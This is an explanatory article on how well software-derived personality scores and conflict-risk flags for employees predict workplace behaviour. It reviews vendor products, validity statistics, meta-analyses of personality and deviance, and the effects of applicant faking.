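# How valid are machine inferences of employee personality and conflict risk?

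## Personality scores, conflict flags and the meaning of validity

Employers have long used personality questionnaires to try to predict how applicants and staff will behave at work. Software now makes the same kind of judgement without a questionnaire, using a recorded interview, a résumé, a photograph or the messages people send one another. Some products also flag exchanges between colleagues as hostile, or people as likely to cause trouble. Psychologists call a score valid to the extent that it reflects the characteristic it is meant to measure. Employers usually also want the score to predict something at work.

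In January 2026, the hiring platform Qureos launched a feature in which its AI interviewer questions applicants and returns a score, a confidence level and a short summary for each trait the recruiter has picked, according to *Personality Analysis* (Zehra, 2026). Dunham (2026) reported in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* that Smarsh and Global Relay sell tools that scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying. Cloverleaf's *AI-Accelerated Team Performance* advertises a coaching platform that combines more than 13 commercial assessments of each employee and flags where friction between colleagues will emerge.

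It is unclear how many employers buy trait scores of this kind. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Assess Personality Using AI* describes them as not yet widely implemented, while *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), which derives scores from photographs, mentions growing use in industry screening.

### Traits, moods and emotions

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and acts. Vendors and laypeople sometimes call it "temperament". Most research and most products use the Big Five traits: conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), agreeableness (being cooperative and considerate), extraversion (being outgoing and assertive), emotional stability (staying calm under strain) and openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences). Many tests instead score neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. Everyone falls somewhere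 on each scale, usually near the middle, so the Big Five does not sort people into types.

An emotion is a short reaction to something in particular, and a mood may last for hours or days. Neither is a trait, but both affect the data used to infer traits. Employers can now track the tone and pitch of staff conversations with customers, as Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports, and a strained voice on one call is evidence about that call. To infer a trait, software needs data from many occasions, varied enough for the effect of any one situation to average out. According to INSEAD Knowledge, it needs a few thousand words per person. If all those words come from one job interview, they still reflect a single, rather tense situation.

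### From behaviour to decision

A machine score is a trait score that software produces from text, speech, video, images or records, without the person filling in a questionnaire. Only part of a person's behaviour leaves data. Software turns that data into a score, using a rule that its makers fitted to a label, meaning a set of known answers that the software learns to reproduce. Someone then treats the score as a forecast of the person's later conduct and bases a decision on it. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are sound.

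The data may miss the behaviour that matters. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that message-scanning tools capture only "fragments of a relationship". They miss everything that happens in person, he said, and harsh wording may be a joke between people who trust each other.

The label causes a subtler problem, because software learns to reproduce the label rather than the trait behind it. INSEAD Knowledge describes one common method. A dictionary called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count sorts a person's words into categories, and earlier research has found how often people who use each category report having a given trait. Words for negative emotion go with neuroticism, mentions of other people with extraversion, and swearing with low agreeableness. The label here is a self-report, so the software inherits the flaws of self-reports, including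 faking, which means answering dishonestly to look better. The method also transfers poorly to groups with different speech habits. On a team where everybody swears, it would give everybody a lower score for agreeableness.

Other makers use an observer's rating as the label, such as the judgement of someone who watched the interview video. Software trained on such ratings learns the impression a person makes, which may or may not be accurate. A third option is an outcome, such as a resignation or a complaint, but this depends on somebody noticing and recording it. For example, in the data set that *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) extends to 19,578 online discussions, a discussion counts as having gone wrong if a moderator removed its last comment for rudeness or hostility, so a model trained on those records learns what moderators remove.

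Even an accurate trait score can be a poor forecast, because people with the same trait have different managers and workloads. A fair forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and that cut-off can cause adverse impact, in which one group passes a selection step at a markedly lower rate than another, even if nobody intended it.

### Three meanings of "conflict risk"

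Vendors describe three different tasks in terms of conflict and risk, and evidence that software does one of them well is not evidence that it does the others well.

One job of these tools is to detect existing hostility. Smarsh's *Agentic AI That Surfaces Non-Financial Risks Early* lists bullying, harassment, discrimination and retaliation among the things its software finds in staff communications. "Early" in the title means after the conduct has taken place but before the matter reaches a regulator or a court. The software marks an exchange between people with a conflict flag, which a human reader can check against the messages.

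Forecasting that a still-civil exchange will turn hostile is harder. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, tested this on discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. After every comment, a language model estimated the probability that the discussion would end in a personal attack, and it raised an alert once the estimate crossed a fixed threshold. Nine volunteers did the same task on 84 discussions, reading comment by comment without knowing how each would end. By their second round they were about as accurate as the model overall. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of the discussions that stayed civil, against 36.2% for the model, but missed more of the real attacks.

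The reason seems to be timing. The model's estimate of the danger fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alerts, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts. The volunteers appear to have recognised which tense moments would pass. They were not simply more cautious, since on average they raised alerts at lower estimated danger than the model did. Kim and colleagues conclude that estimating a risk and deciding to act on it are separate problems, which existing forecasting systems treat as one. The sample is small and the people in it were strangers on a forum, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for an office.

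Those figures also depend on how common attacks were. The volunteers caught 55.6% of the real attacks (their recall), and 75.9% of their alerts were right (their precision). But the researchers chose the discussions so that half ended in an attack, and this base rate is surely much lower at work. If one exchange in 20 turned hostile and the volunteers' error rates stayed the same, they would catch about 28 of the 50 hostile exchanges in every 1,000 and raise about 148 false alarms, so roughly one alert in six would be right.

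Rating a person as likely to cause trouble is the most ambitious of the three. It produces a conflict-risk score, which describes the person rather than any message they wrote to a colleague. Fama (2025), which screens online posts for employers, launched a service that rechecks current staff at intervals for threats and harassment. The company says its wider purpose is to help organisations judge how a candidate might act around coworkers or customers. Fama (2026) reported that 6.45% of its screenings flagged misconduct risks. To judge whether those flags predict behaviour, an employer would need to know what share of flagged and unflagged people went on to mistreat a colleague.

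Some employers do this informally. Braun (2025) reported in *This Moderna leader uses AI to resolve conflict on the executive team* that Tracey Franklin, Moderna's chief people and digital technology officer, put the personality results of the company's executives into a custom chatbot. She asked it how they would react to a proposal, or how to reconcile two of them. Franklin's chatbot and Cloverleaf's platform both start from ordinary assessments and use AI only for the forecast. Franklin found the chatbot useful, but nobody appears to have checked whether its predictions came true more often than a colleague's guesses would have.

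A flag on a message can also lead to a score for its sender. Microsoft documents this in Purview Insider Risk Management, a product that looks for data leaks and security violations by staff. Its "risky users" templates can start scoring an employee's activity after a message with possibly threatening, harassing or discriminatory text, or after a poor performance review. No one has to investigate the message alert first. The product hides users' names by default, and it scores risk to data and security, not to colleagues. Still, a mistaken flag on one message could put its sender under closer watch.

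### What a correlation means for people

Nearly all the evidence on these scores consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. At 0 there is no linear relation, and at 1 one measure determines the other exactly. Most people find the values in between hard to interpret, so it helps to turn r into a count of people.

Suppose that scores and job performance both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Take everyone who scores above the median, the middle score. The share of them who also turn out to be above-median performers is

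1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. In standard units, performance equals r times the score plus independent noise. When each person's score is plotted against their noise, the points scatter evenly in every direction, so the share of people in any sector is proportional to its angle. High scorers fill half the plane, or 180 degrees, and high performers occupy 90 degrees plus the arcsine of r within that half.

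| Correlation (r) | Above-median scorers who prove above-median performers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.21 | 57% |
| 0.42 | 64% |
| 0.60 | 70% |

At r = 0.21, then, an employer who picks from the top half by score gets 57 good performers in every 100, where a coin would have given 50. For a firm that hires thousands, seven in 100 may be worth paying for. For one applicant it is thin evidence, since 43 of the 100 people with "good" scores prove to be below-median performers. (Cut-offs other than the median give other shares.)

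Statistical significance can't replace this sort of count. INSEAD Knowledge warns that even a tiny correlation can be significant in a large dataset. With 3,400 people, a correlation of r = 0.04 is significant at the usual 5% level, but it moves the share only from 50% to 51%.

### Reliability, agreement and prediction

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same person the same score on repeated or equivalent measurement. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested the reliability of two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It set up ten identical job listings and ten test candidates with identical CVs, and sent one candidate to each listing. Both platforms gave the identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The scores measured how well the CV matched the job,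 not personality, but the same test would work just as well on a trait score.

Convergent validity is how closely a score matches another accepted measure of the same trait. In *How social media expression can reveal personality*, software scored people on the Big Five from their posts. When the researchers split the data in half and scored each half separately, the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, which is good reliability. The correlation with the same people's questionnaires was only 0.44 to 0.48. By the formula above, about 35 of every 100 people whom the software put in the upper half on a trait would be in the lower half on the questionnaire. The researchers computed the correlation with the questionnaires over all 3,411 people in the data, who may include those the software learned from. If so, the true correlation is lower.

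Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters, such as job performance. To measure it, an employer could score applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and a year later compare the scores with the new hires' work. Psychologists also use the term criterion-related validity, where the criterion is the outcome. Some sources use these words differently. The social media study uses "criterion validity" for its match with questionnaires, although no outcome at work is involved, and Zehra applies "validated" to the Big Five model and to the interview questions. Validating the model or the questions would not show that the scores from Qureos's interviewer predict anything.

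High reliability does not make a score predictive. eCampusOntario's *9.8 Validity in Selection Testing* gives the example of someone who measures self-esteem by the length of the index finger. The measurements would be nearly the same every time but would have nothing to do with self-esteem.

A machine score can agree with a personality questionnaire without predicting job performance. Suppose the machine score correlates 0.46 with the questionnaire, and the questionnaire correlates 0.21 with performance. The machine score's correlation with performance could then be anywhere from -0.77 to 0.96. If the machine score relates to performance only through what it shares with the questionnaire, the correlation is the product of the two, about 0.10, which would place about 53 people in 100 in the correct half for performance. The true correlation could be lower, or it could be higher if the way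 people talk reveals something about their work that they leave out of a questionnaire. Only a study that compares machine scores with people's later performance can measure it.

A score's predictive validity can never exceed the square root of its reliability, an inequality that appears in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*. An observed score is the person's true score plus random error, and random error cannot predict anything. The observed score's correlation with an outcome therefore equals the true score's correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, and the true score's correlation is at most 1. The limit is 0.92 for a score with a reliability of 0.85 and 0.60 for one with a reliability of 0.36. Real scores should fall far below their limits, because a score reaches its limit only when the outcome is exactly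 what the test measures.

Measurement error in the outcome lowers the limit further. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old handbook, gives the maximum correlation as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and adds that foremen's ratings of their workers are usually not very reliable. If the score's reliability is 0.85 and that of the ratings is 0.50, the highest possible correlation is 0.65.

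Researchers often correct for measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of a measure's reliability. A correlation of 0.21 with ratings of reliability 0.50 becomes 0.30. Correcting for error in the outcome is reasonable, because employers care about how people work, not how a supervisor happened to rate them. Correcting for error in the score as well gives a figure that no employer can obtain, because the score an employer uses still contains that error.

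## How well personality questionnaires predict behaviour at work

Software that infers personality can help an employer only if personality is related to how people behave at work. Almost all the evidence for this link comes from questionnaires, whose scores psychologists have compared with job performance in hundreds of studies.

### How researchers test a questionnaire

Validation studies correlate workers' questionnaire scores with a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. In a predictive study, people take the questionnaire as applicants and their supervisors rate them later. In a concurrent study, current staff take it and their supervisors rate them at about the same time. Most published studies are concurrent. Applicants have more reason than current staff to fake their answers, so a questionnaire may predict performance less well in hiring than these studies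 suggest.

Most studies are small, so a single one is rarely conclusive. In an older series of US government studies of an aptitude test, the average study had 75 workers. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study of that size could easily find anything from -0.03 to 0.41 by chance.

A meta-analysis gets round this by pooling many studies. According to SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, researchers define the question, collect the relevant studies, adjust each correlation for known weaknesses in the studies, and summarise the results. Larger studies usually count for more in the average.

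Two adjustments to the correlations matter most. The first corrects for error in the supervisors' ratings. It raises every correlation by 29% if the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, a common estimate for two supervisors rating the same worker. The second corrects for restriction of range, which means that test scores vary less among the people in a study than among the applicants an employer chooses from.

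Take an employer who hires only applicants with scores in the top half. The standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) is then only about 0.6 times as large among the people hired as among all applicants. A correlation of 0.21 among applicants would show up as about 0.13 among staff, because the low scorers are missing. Researchers can undo this shrinkage if they know U, the standard deviation among applicants divided by that among staff:

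corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here U is about 1.67, and the formula turns 0.13 back into 0.21. (This version assumes that the employer hired on the test score alone. Other formulas cover mixed cases.)

### Why the estimates fell in 2022

Researchers who pool studies seldom know U for each one. For decades they averaged U over the few studies that reported it and applied that average to the rest. In a 1994 meta-analysis of job interviews, 14 of 245 studies reported U. Applying their average of 1.47 raised the estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, from 0.37 to 0.51.

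Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that this practice had inflated the estimates for many hiring methods. Only a study with data on applicants can report U, so the values came from predictive studies, where the employer had often used the test to choose staff. In a concurrent study, staff take the test after the employer has chosen them in some other way, perhaps by interview. That selection narrows the range of their scores only to the extent that the test correlates with the method the employer used.

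That correlation is usually modest. Sackett and colleagues found none above about 0.50 between different types of hiring method. They calculated that, at 0.50 or below, the spread among staff is at least 90% of the spread among applicants if the employer hired more than one applicant in ten. The proper correction would then be about 10% at most, whereas the usual one had added about 40% to the estimates for interviews and tests of general mental ability. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), they estimated that about 80% of studies were concurrent.

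They therefore left out the range correction wherever they had no sound basis for it. The estimated validity of structured interviews fell from 0.51 to 0.42, which made them the best single predictor. The estimate for mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and a later analysis of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23.

The 2023 paper also estimates the validity of personality questionnaires, both in general and for those whose items refer specifically to behaviour at work. In the table below, validity is the average correlation with supervisors' ratings after correction. The last column gives the value that validity should fall below in one setting out of ten.

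| Method | Average validity | Standard deviation between settings | Value that one setting in ten falls below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness, questionnaires in general | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness, items about work | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness, questionnaires in general | 0.10 | 0.14 | -0.08 |
| Agreeableness, items about work | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Emotional stability, questionnaires in general | 0.09 | 0.08 | -0.01 |
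| Emotional stability, items about work | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion, questionnaires in general | 0.11 | 0.13 | -0.06 |
| Openness, questionnaires in general | 0.06 | 0.07 | -0.03 |
| Integrity tests | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Structured interviews | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.19 | 0.16 | -0.01 |

Counted in people, 57 of every 100 high scorers on a general conscientiousness questionnaire would be above-median performers, against 64 for a structured interview.

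In the meta-analyses behind the general estimates, the average correlations with performance were even smaller before any correction, ranging from 0.11 to 0.21 for conscientiousness and from 0.06 to 0.13 for agreeableness.

Questionnaires that add "at work" to the items, or tell people to answer for how they behave at work, have a validity of 0.23 for emotional stability, compared with 0.09 for general questionnaires. A plausible reason is that many people are calmer or more careful at work than at home, and answers to a general question mix the two. All the work-specific figures come from a single meta-analysis, so they are less certain than the general ones.

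### How much validity varies between workplaces

The validity of personality questionnaires varies widely between workplaces. For agreeableness, the average validity is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.14. If validities follow a bell curve, more agreeable workers would get worse ratings in roughly a quarter of settings. The same calculation gives 13% for emotional stability and 8% for conscientiousness. Validity varies widely even for structured interviews, and Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of it as 0.42 "plus or minus .24".

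Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between jobs, since agreeableness may matter more in a team than in solitary work. Some of it comes from the ratings. Researchers often don't report whether "overall performance" covers only a worker's own tasks or also how they treat colleagues.

The table's figure of 0.31 for integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to rule-breaking, is uncertain because it averages two conflicting meta-analysis results, 0.44 and 0.18. Both meta-analyses focused on applicants, and each covered roughly 7,000 people. A 2012 attempt to reconcile them failed, partly because neither was published with enough detail for anyone to recheck the data.

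Personality also adds little once an employer has better information. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining six predictors. Structured interviews received 0.39, integrity tests 0.28, scored questions about a person's past 0.26 and mental ability 0.23. Conscientiousness received -0.04, which is close to zero, presumably because the other measures already capture what it offers. Employers like personality tests partly because Black and White applicants score more alike on them than on ability tests, but adding a conscientiousness score to the other methods would improve accuracy very little.

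### Objections to the revised figures

Several selection researchers rejected the revision. Some cited older findings that concurrent and predictive studies of ability tests produce similar correlations, which suggests that range restriction is similar in both. They also objected that Sackett's group had inferred a small restriction without measuring the spread of scores in the studies concerned. On this view, omitting a correction because data are missing biases the estimate, even if the omission seems cautious.

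Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, added that people sort themselves into jobs that suit their abilities, so staff in the same job would be alike in ability even if no employer had tested them. He also thought the new figures depended on too many subjective choices. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower figures but doubted that corrected validities should be used in hiring at all.

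In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered the point about older findings with a 1984 meta-analysis that their critics had cited. For ability tests, the meta-analysis reported a raw correlation of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test to hire, and 0.26 where the employer had. This pattern is expected if range restriction comes mainly from hiring on the test. Sackett and colleagues also analysed data on about 38,000 people from the newer government aptitude studies and estimated that scores varied only 6% more among applicants than among staff.

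They accepted that heavy range restriction can occur in concurrent studies. In a separate paper, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023), they argued that such cases are too uncommon to make up most of the pooled studies. They replied to Schoen that an employer needs to know how a method works among applicants, so a correction is right in principle when the necessary data exist.

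The dispute hardly matters for personality, because personality scores lose less of their range than ability scores do. One meta-analysis from 2003 used a U of about 1.2 for each of the five traits. Applying that value to every study, as the critics might wish, would raise conscientiousness from 0.21 to 0.25, agreeableness from 0.10 to 0.12 and emotional stability from 0.09 to 0.11. An employer should not take any of these figures as the validity to expect in its own workplace. Sackett and colleagues describe their averages as a road map to methods that are more or less likely to be useful.

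### Whether such correlations justify use in hiring

Psychologists were already debating this in 2007, when Frederick Morgeson and five co-authors published a sceptical review in *Personnel Psychology*. They argued that personality tests predict overall job performance very poorly and that nobody can reliably prevent faking. They concluded that employers should probably not use many of the published self-report tests to choose staff.

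*In support of personality assessment in organizational settings* (Ones and colleagues, 2007) replied that the sceptics had used the wrong standard, because employers can combine traits and care about more outcomes than overall performance. Based on the later general estimates, the best combination of the five traits would correlate at 0.28 with performance if the traits were unrelated, against 0.21 for conscientiousness alone. The real gain is probably smaller, because people who score well on one trait tend to score well on others.

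Robert Tett and Neil Christiansen gave a different answer in the same journal. They argued that a trait may help in one job and hurt in another, so averaging over all jobs cancels out real relations. Researchers who first study the job and then pick the traits that should matter find higher correlations.

The later figures partly support both sides. General questionnaires are about as weak as Morgeson's group thought. But the results for agreeableness range from clearly negative to clearly positive, as Tett and Christiansen would expect, and questions about work predict better for every trait. If Tett and Christiansen are right, an employer also has to know whether a trait helps or hinders in a particular job, and a vendor that sells the same trait profile for every role has not worked that out.

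### Traits and mistreatment of colleagues

Overall ratings give little information about conflict, so researchers who study it use another outcome, workplace deviance. Interpersonal deviance includes bullying, gossip and harassment, and organisational deviance includes theft, sabotage and lateness. The meta-analysis *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates* (Berry, Ones and Sackett, 2007) found that the two correlate at 0.62, so people who do one tend to do the other. Two Big Five traits relate to them differently: agreeableness is linked more strongly to interpersonal deviance, and conscientiousness is linked more strongly to organisational deviance.

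Correlations with workplace deviance are clearly larger than those with job performance. In *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance*, Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues (2019) combined the two kinds of deviance and found corrected correlations of -0.37 for conscientiousness, -0.36 for agreeableness and 0.19 for neuroticism. The negative correlations mean that more conscientious and more agreeable people report less deviance. Extraversion and openness were barely related to deviance. Together the Big Five explained 19% of the variation in deviance between people, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44.

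Pletzer and colleagues also tested HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility, a tendency to be sincere, fair and free of greed. HEXACO accounted for 32% of the variance in misconduct, and honesty-humility was the strongest single predictor. A product that scores only the Big Five therefore leaves out the trait most closely tied to misconduct.

Newer meta-analyses report similar results for interpersonal deviance. *A Meta-Analysis of Interpersonal and Organizational Workplace Deviance Research* (Mackey and colleagues, 2021) pooled 156 samples with 42,239 people on that outcome. According to ScienceForWork's *Decoding Workplace Deviance*, low agreeableness, hostility and a tendency to dwell on negative emotions were strong predictors, while age, gender and length of service were weak to moderate ones. *Portrait of a workplace deviant* (Ellen and colleagues, 2021) compared the Big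 Five with the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of restraint). Agreeableness, Machiavellianism and psychopathy mattered most for interpersonal deviance.

These figures depend heavily on what people are willing to admit. Kluemper, McLarty and Bing (2015) pointed out that the meta-analytic findings on the Big Five and deviance rest on self-reported traits. In many of the studies, the same people also report their own misconduct. One widely used questionnaire, by Bennett and Robinson, asks workers how often they have, for example, been rude to a colleague. Berry, Ones and Sackett found that some of the relations differed depending on whether a study used it.

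In *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) recruited 762 adults from two online platforms and kept about 700 after removing people without jobs and careless answers. Participants filled in two personality questionnaires and rated how often they committed various forms of misconduct, such as arguing or fighting with a co-worker, on a scale from "never" to "every day". The researchers did not check these ratings with supervisors or colleagues, or against personnel files. Scales for attention-seeking, risk-taking and passive resistance were the best predictors of interpersonal deviance. Three of the four researchers work for Hogan Assessment Systems, which publishes both questionnaires.

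When the same person reports both their personality and their conduct, part of the correlation may come from how they answer questions. Some people admit faults more readily than others. If this tendency accounted for 15% of the variance in each measure, the two would correlate at 0.15 even if the trait had no effect on conduct. The questions can also overlap. The Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, measures agreeableness partly by asking whether a person starts quarrels. If a later question asks about arguing with colleagues, the two answers will correlate partly because they describe the same behaviour.

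Correlations with recorded incidents could be too low, because supervisors miss most rudeness and gossip and formal complaints capture even less. They therefore don't show that the true relation is close to zero. The figure of -0.36 for agreeableness is better read as the relation between two self-descriptions than as a measure of how well questionnaires predict incidents.

### Perpetrators and targets with similar scores

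The evidence on perpetrators of workplace bullying is more limited. Sui, Malik and colleagues (2026) carried out a new meta-analysis, *Dark Triad traits and workplace bullying*, because it was still unclear which personality traits consistently predict who bullies.

*Exposure to workplace bullying* cites a meta-analysis in which people who reported being harassed were higher in neuroticism and lower in agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. High neuroticism, low agreeableness and low conscientiousness are also associated with committing deviance, so a conflict-risk score based on these traits could not separate likely offenders from likely victims. An employer who used it to screen people out would turn away some of both.

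Targets may score this way for several reasons. Some people may irritate their colleagues and provoke hostility. Others may be quicker to read an ambiguous remark as harassment. Or the harassment may come first and change the person. Rosander and Nielsen (2026), in *Being nice, outgoing, curious, organized, and calm*, followed 2,024 Swedish workers over time to test which comes first. Neuroticism predicted later bullying, and bullying predicted later neuroticism. An employee may therefore score high on neuroticism because a colleague has been bullying them, and a company that treats this score as a warning about the employee would be mistaking an effect of the bullying for its cause.

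*Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, a meta-analysis of rudeness at work from the point of view of those who experience it, found that incivility was more strongly associated with an uncivil or unsupportive climate than with personality traits. A personality score leaves out the climate, which an employer can do more to change than personality.

### What a validity figure implies for one person

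Any one person's score is imprecise. In Boudreaux and colleagues' study, the scale closest to conscientiousness had a respectable reliability of 0.80. Even so, someone whose true level is exactly average would score anywhere from the 19th to the 81st percentile 95% of the time.

Serious misconduct is also hard to predict because it is rare. In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees, 50 will seriously mistreat a colleague in the coming year, and the firm flags the 100 people with the lowest scores for agreeableness. If the correlation of 0.36 holds for real incidents and both measures follow a bell curve, which is generous to the test, about 14 of the 100 flagged people would go on to mistreat someone. That is nearly three times the rate in the whole workforce, so the score is informative about the group. But the other 86 flagged people would not mistreat anyone, and 36 of the 50 offenders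 would not have been flagged.

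## Faking by applicants and its effect on validity

Applicants have more reason to fake than current staff, whom most validation studies test, and they can easily guess which answer an employer prefers to a question about leaving tasks unfinished. *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) cites several studies that put the share of applicants who fake at 30% to 50%. Employers need to know whether applicants' scores still predict how they will work.

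### How researchers study faking

In the simplest experiments on faking, researchers ask one group to answer honestly and another to try to look ideal for a job, or they ask the same people to do both. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, cite a meta-analysis in which faking raised scores by 0.50 standard deviations when the two groups were different people, and by 0.70 when the same people did both. These experiments show how far people can raise their scores when told to fake. Real applicants may fake less because they fear getting caught or dislike lying.

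Other studies compare real applicants with non-applicants, often current staff. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 of them. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. A gap of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about 67% of non-applicants. The pattern across traits was different in sales and some other jobs, which suggests that applicants inflate the traits they think the job needs. However, the two groups are made up of different people, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between them.

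Researchers can avoid that problem by testing the same people twice. In *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to fill in the same questionnaire again, this time honestly, and found that a significant number had faked the first time. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled studies that tested real applicants twice, and ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) summarises their result as real but moderate faking. Retests may understate faking, since people who exaggerated the first time may exaggerate again to stay consistent.

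In *Valence, instrumentality, expectancy, and ability as determinants of faking*, Dunlop, Holtrop and colleagues gave 398 online workers a personality questionnaire for research purposes. Three months later they invited all of them to compete for a real, well-paid, one-off job, and 201 accepted. Because the research questionnaire came first, workers had no earlier exaggerated answers to repeat in it. However, a one-off online job is worth less to applicants than a career.

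To assess validity, researchers also need to know how well applicants later performed on the job, and employers learn this only about the applicants they hire. Such studies are expensive, and researchers often struggle to get access to real applicants.

### How faking lowers validity

Faking does harm because some applicants fake a lot and others not at all, which changes their rank order. If all of them added the same number of points to their scores, the correlation with performance would not change. In an extreme case described by Watrin and colleagues, three of 100 applicants fake their way to the top and the employer has three vacancies, so every hire rests on a false score. The correlation over all 100 applicants might still fall only slightly.

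A little algebra shows how much validity should survive. Suppose that faked scores predict performance only because they still partly reflect the trait, and that the random errors in the honest and faked scores are unrelated. Then

validity of faked scores / validity of honest scores = r(honest, faked) / reliability of honest scores

In some experiments that instruct people to fake, people's honest and faked scores correlate below 0.50. If the honest scores have a reliability of 0.80, the faked scores would keep less than 63% of the honest scores' validity. Real applicants' scores should keep more, because their rank order changes less than it does in these experiments.

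Faking does the most damage among the top scorers, where fakers displace honest applicants. The test publisher Hogrefe therefore recommends in *Faking Personality Assessment* that employers use personality tests to reject the lowest-scoring 10% to 20% of applicants rather than to pick the best. This limits the damage, but an honest applicant with a low score can still lose out to someone who would have scored just as low without lying.

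### Three meta-analyses that disagree

Watrin and colleagues searched 40 years of journal articles for studies that compared conscientiousness questionnaires with supervisors' ratings, and found 102 usable samples with 23,305 people. The average uncorrected correlation was 0.18 among staff and 0.14 among applicants, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that faking is harmless, and Watrin and colleagues do not present it as evidence of that. Only ten of the samples consisted of applicants, and about 12% of the studies tested real applicants first and measured their performance later. The 95% confidence interval for applicants runs from 0.08 to 0.20, which is consistent with no loss of validity or with a loss of more than half. If applicants' true validity were a third lower than that of staff, a comparison this imprecise would reach significance less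 than half the time.

Two newer meta-analyses found a clear loss of validity: *Evaluating the impact of faking on the criterion-related validity of personality assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) and *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025).

Speer and colleagues collected 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest group and one group that had a reason to look good. Depending on the trait, correlations with outcomes were 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the motivated group, or 64% to 72% of those in the honest group. The loss was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the two traits that applicants inflate most. In 55 of the pairs, the motivated group had been told to fake, but validity also fell in the 25 pairs with real applicants, including when the outcome was a manager's rating.

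Loy and colleagues compared separate sets of studies and found an average validity of 0.17 in low-stakes settings and 0.13 in high-stakes settings such as hiring. In matched studies the gap was much wider, at 0.27 versus 0.12.

Matching probably explains much of the disagreement. The validity of conscientiousness varies so much between workplaces that comparing separate sets of studies can easily miss a difference of 0.05, because the jobs, tests and supervisors also differ. A matched comparison holds more of these factors constant, so it can detect a smaller effect.

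The estimates for applicants are very close, at 0.14 from Watrin's group and 0.13 and 0.12 from Loy's. The two groups differ mainly in the honest validity they compare these estimates with. Loy's matched figure of 0.27 is high for a personality test and well above the 0.17 in the same paper's unmatched studies, so the matched studies may not be typical. It is therefore less certain that validity falls by more than half, as they imply, than that it falls at all. Speer's loss of about a third, or the loss of nearly a quarter in both unmatched comparisons, seems a safer guide.

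The newer papers mean that employers should discount any validity figure that comes from staff. If faking removes 28% to 36% of the validity of a general conscientiousness questionnaire, the estimate of 0.21 falls to between 0.13 and 0.15. Of every 100 high scorers, 54 or 55 would then be above-median performers, not 57. (The true discount may be slightly smaller, because some of the studies behind the 0.21 did test applicants.)

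Loy and colleagues advise employers to rely on evidence from low-stakes settings only until they have data from applicants. Neil Christiansen and Robert Tett, two of the paper's five authors, defended personality testing in the 2007 debate. Speer and colleagues take a milder view and stress that the tests generally kept a useful level of validity even when people had a motive to fake.

Both meta-analyses can include only released results. Watrin and colleagues suspect that test companies hold back studies with disappointing results. If so, the true figures for applicants would be even lower.

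### Why faked scores still predict something

People who fake well may have abilities that help them at work. To fake a profile, an applicant has to work out what the employer wants and which answers would show it. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, tested this skill by asking people to fake answers for three common jobs and comparing these with an expert profile of the ideal worker. Studies of this kind link faking ability to reasoning, knowledge and interpersonal skill, all of which are related to job performance.

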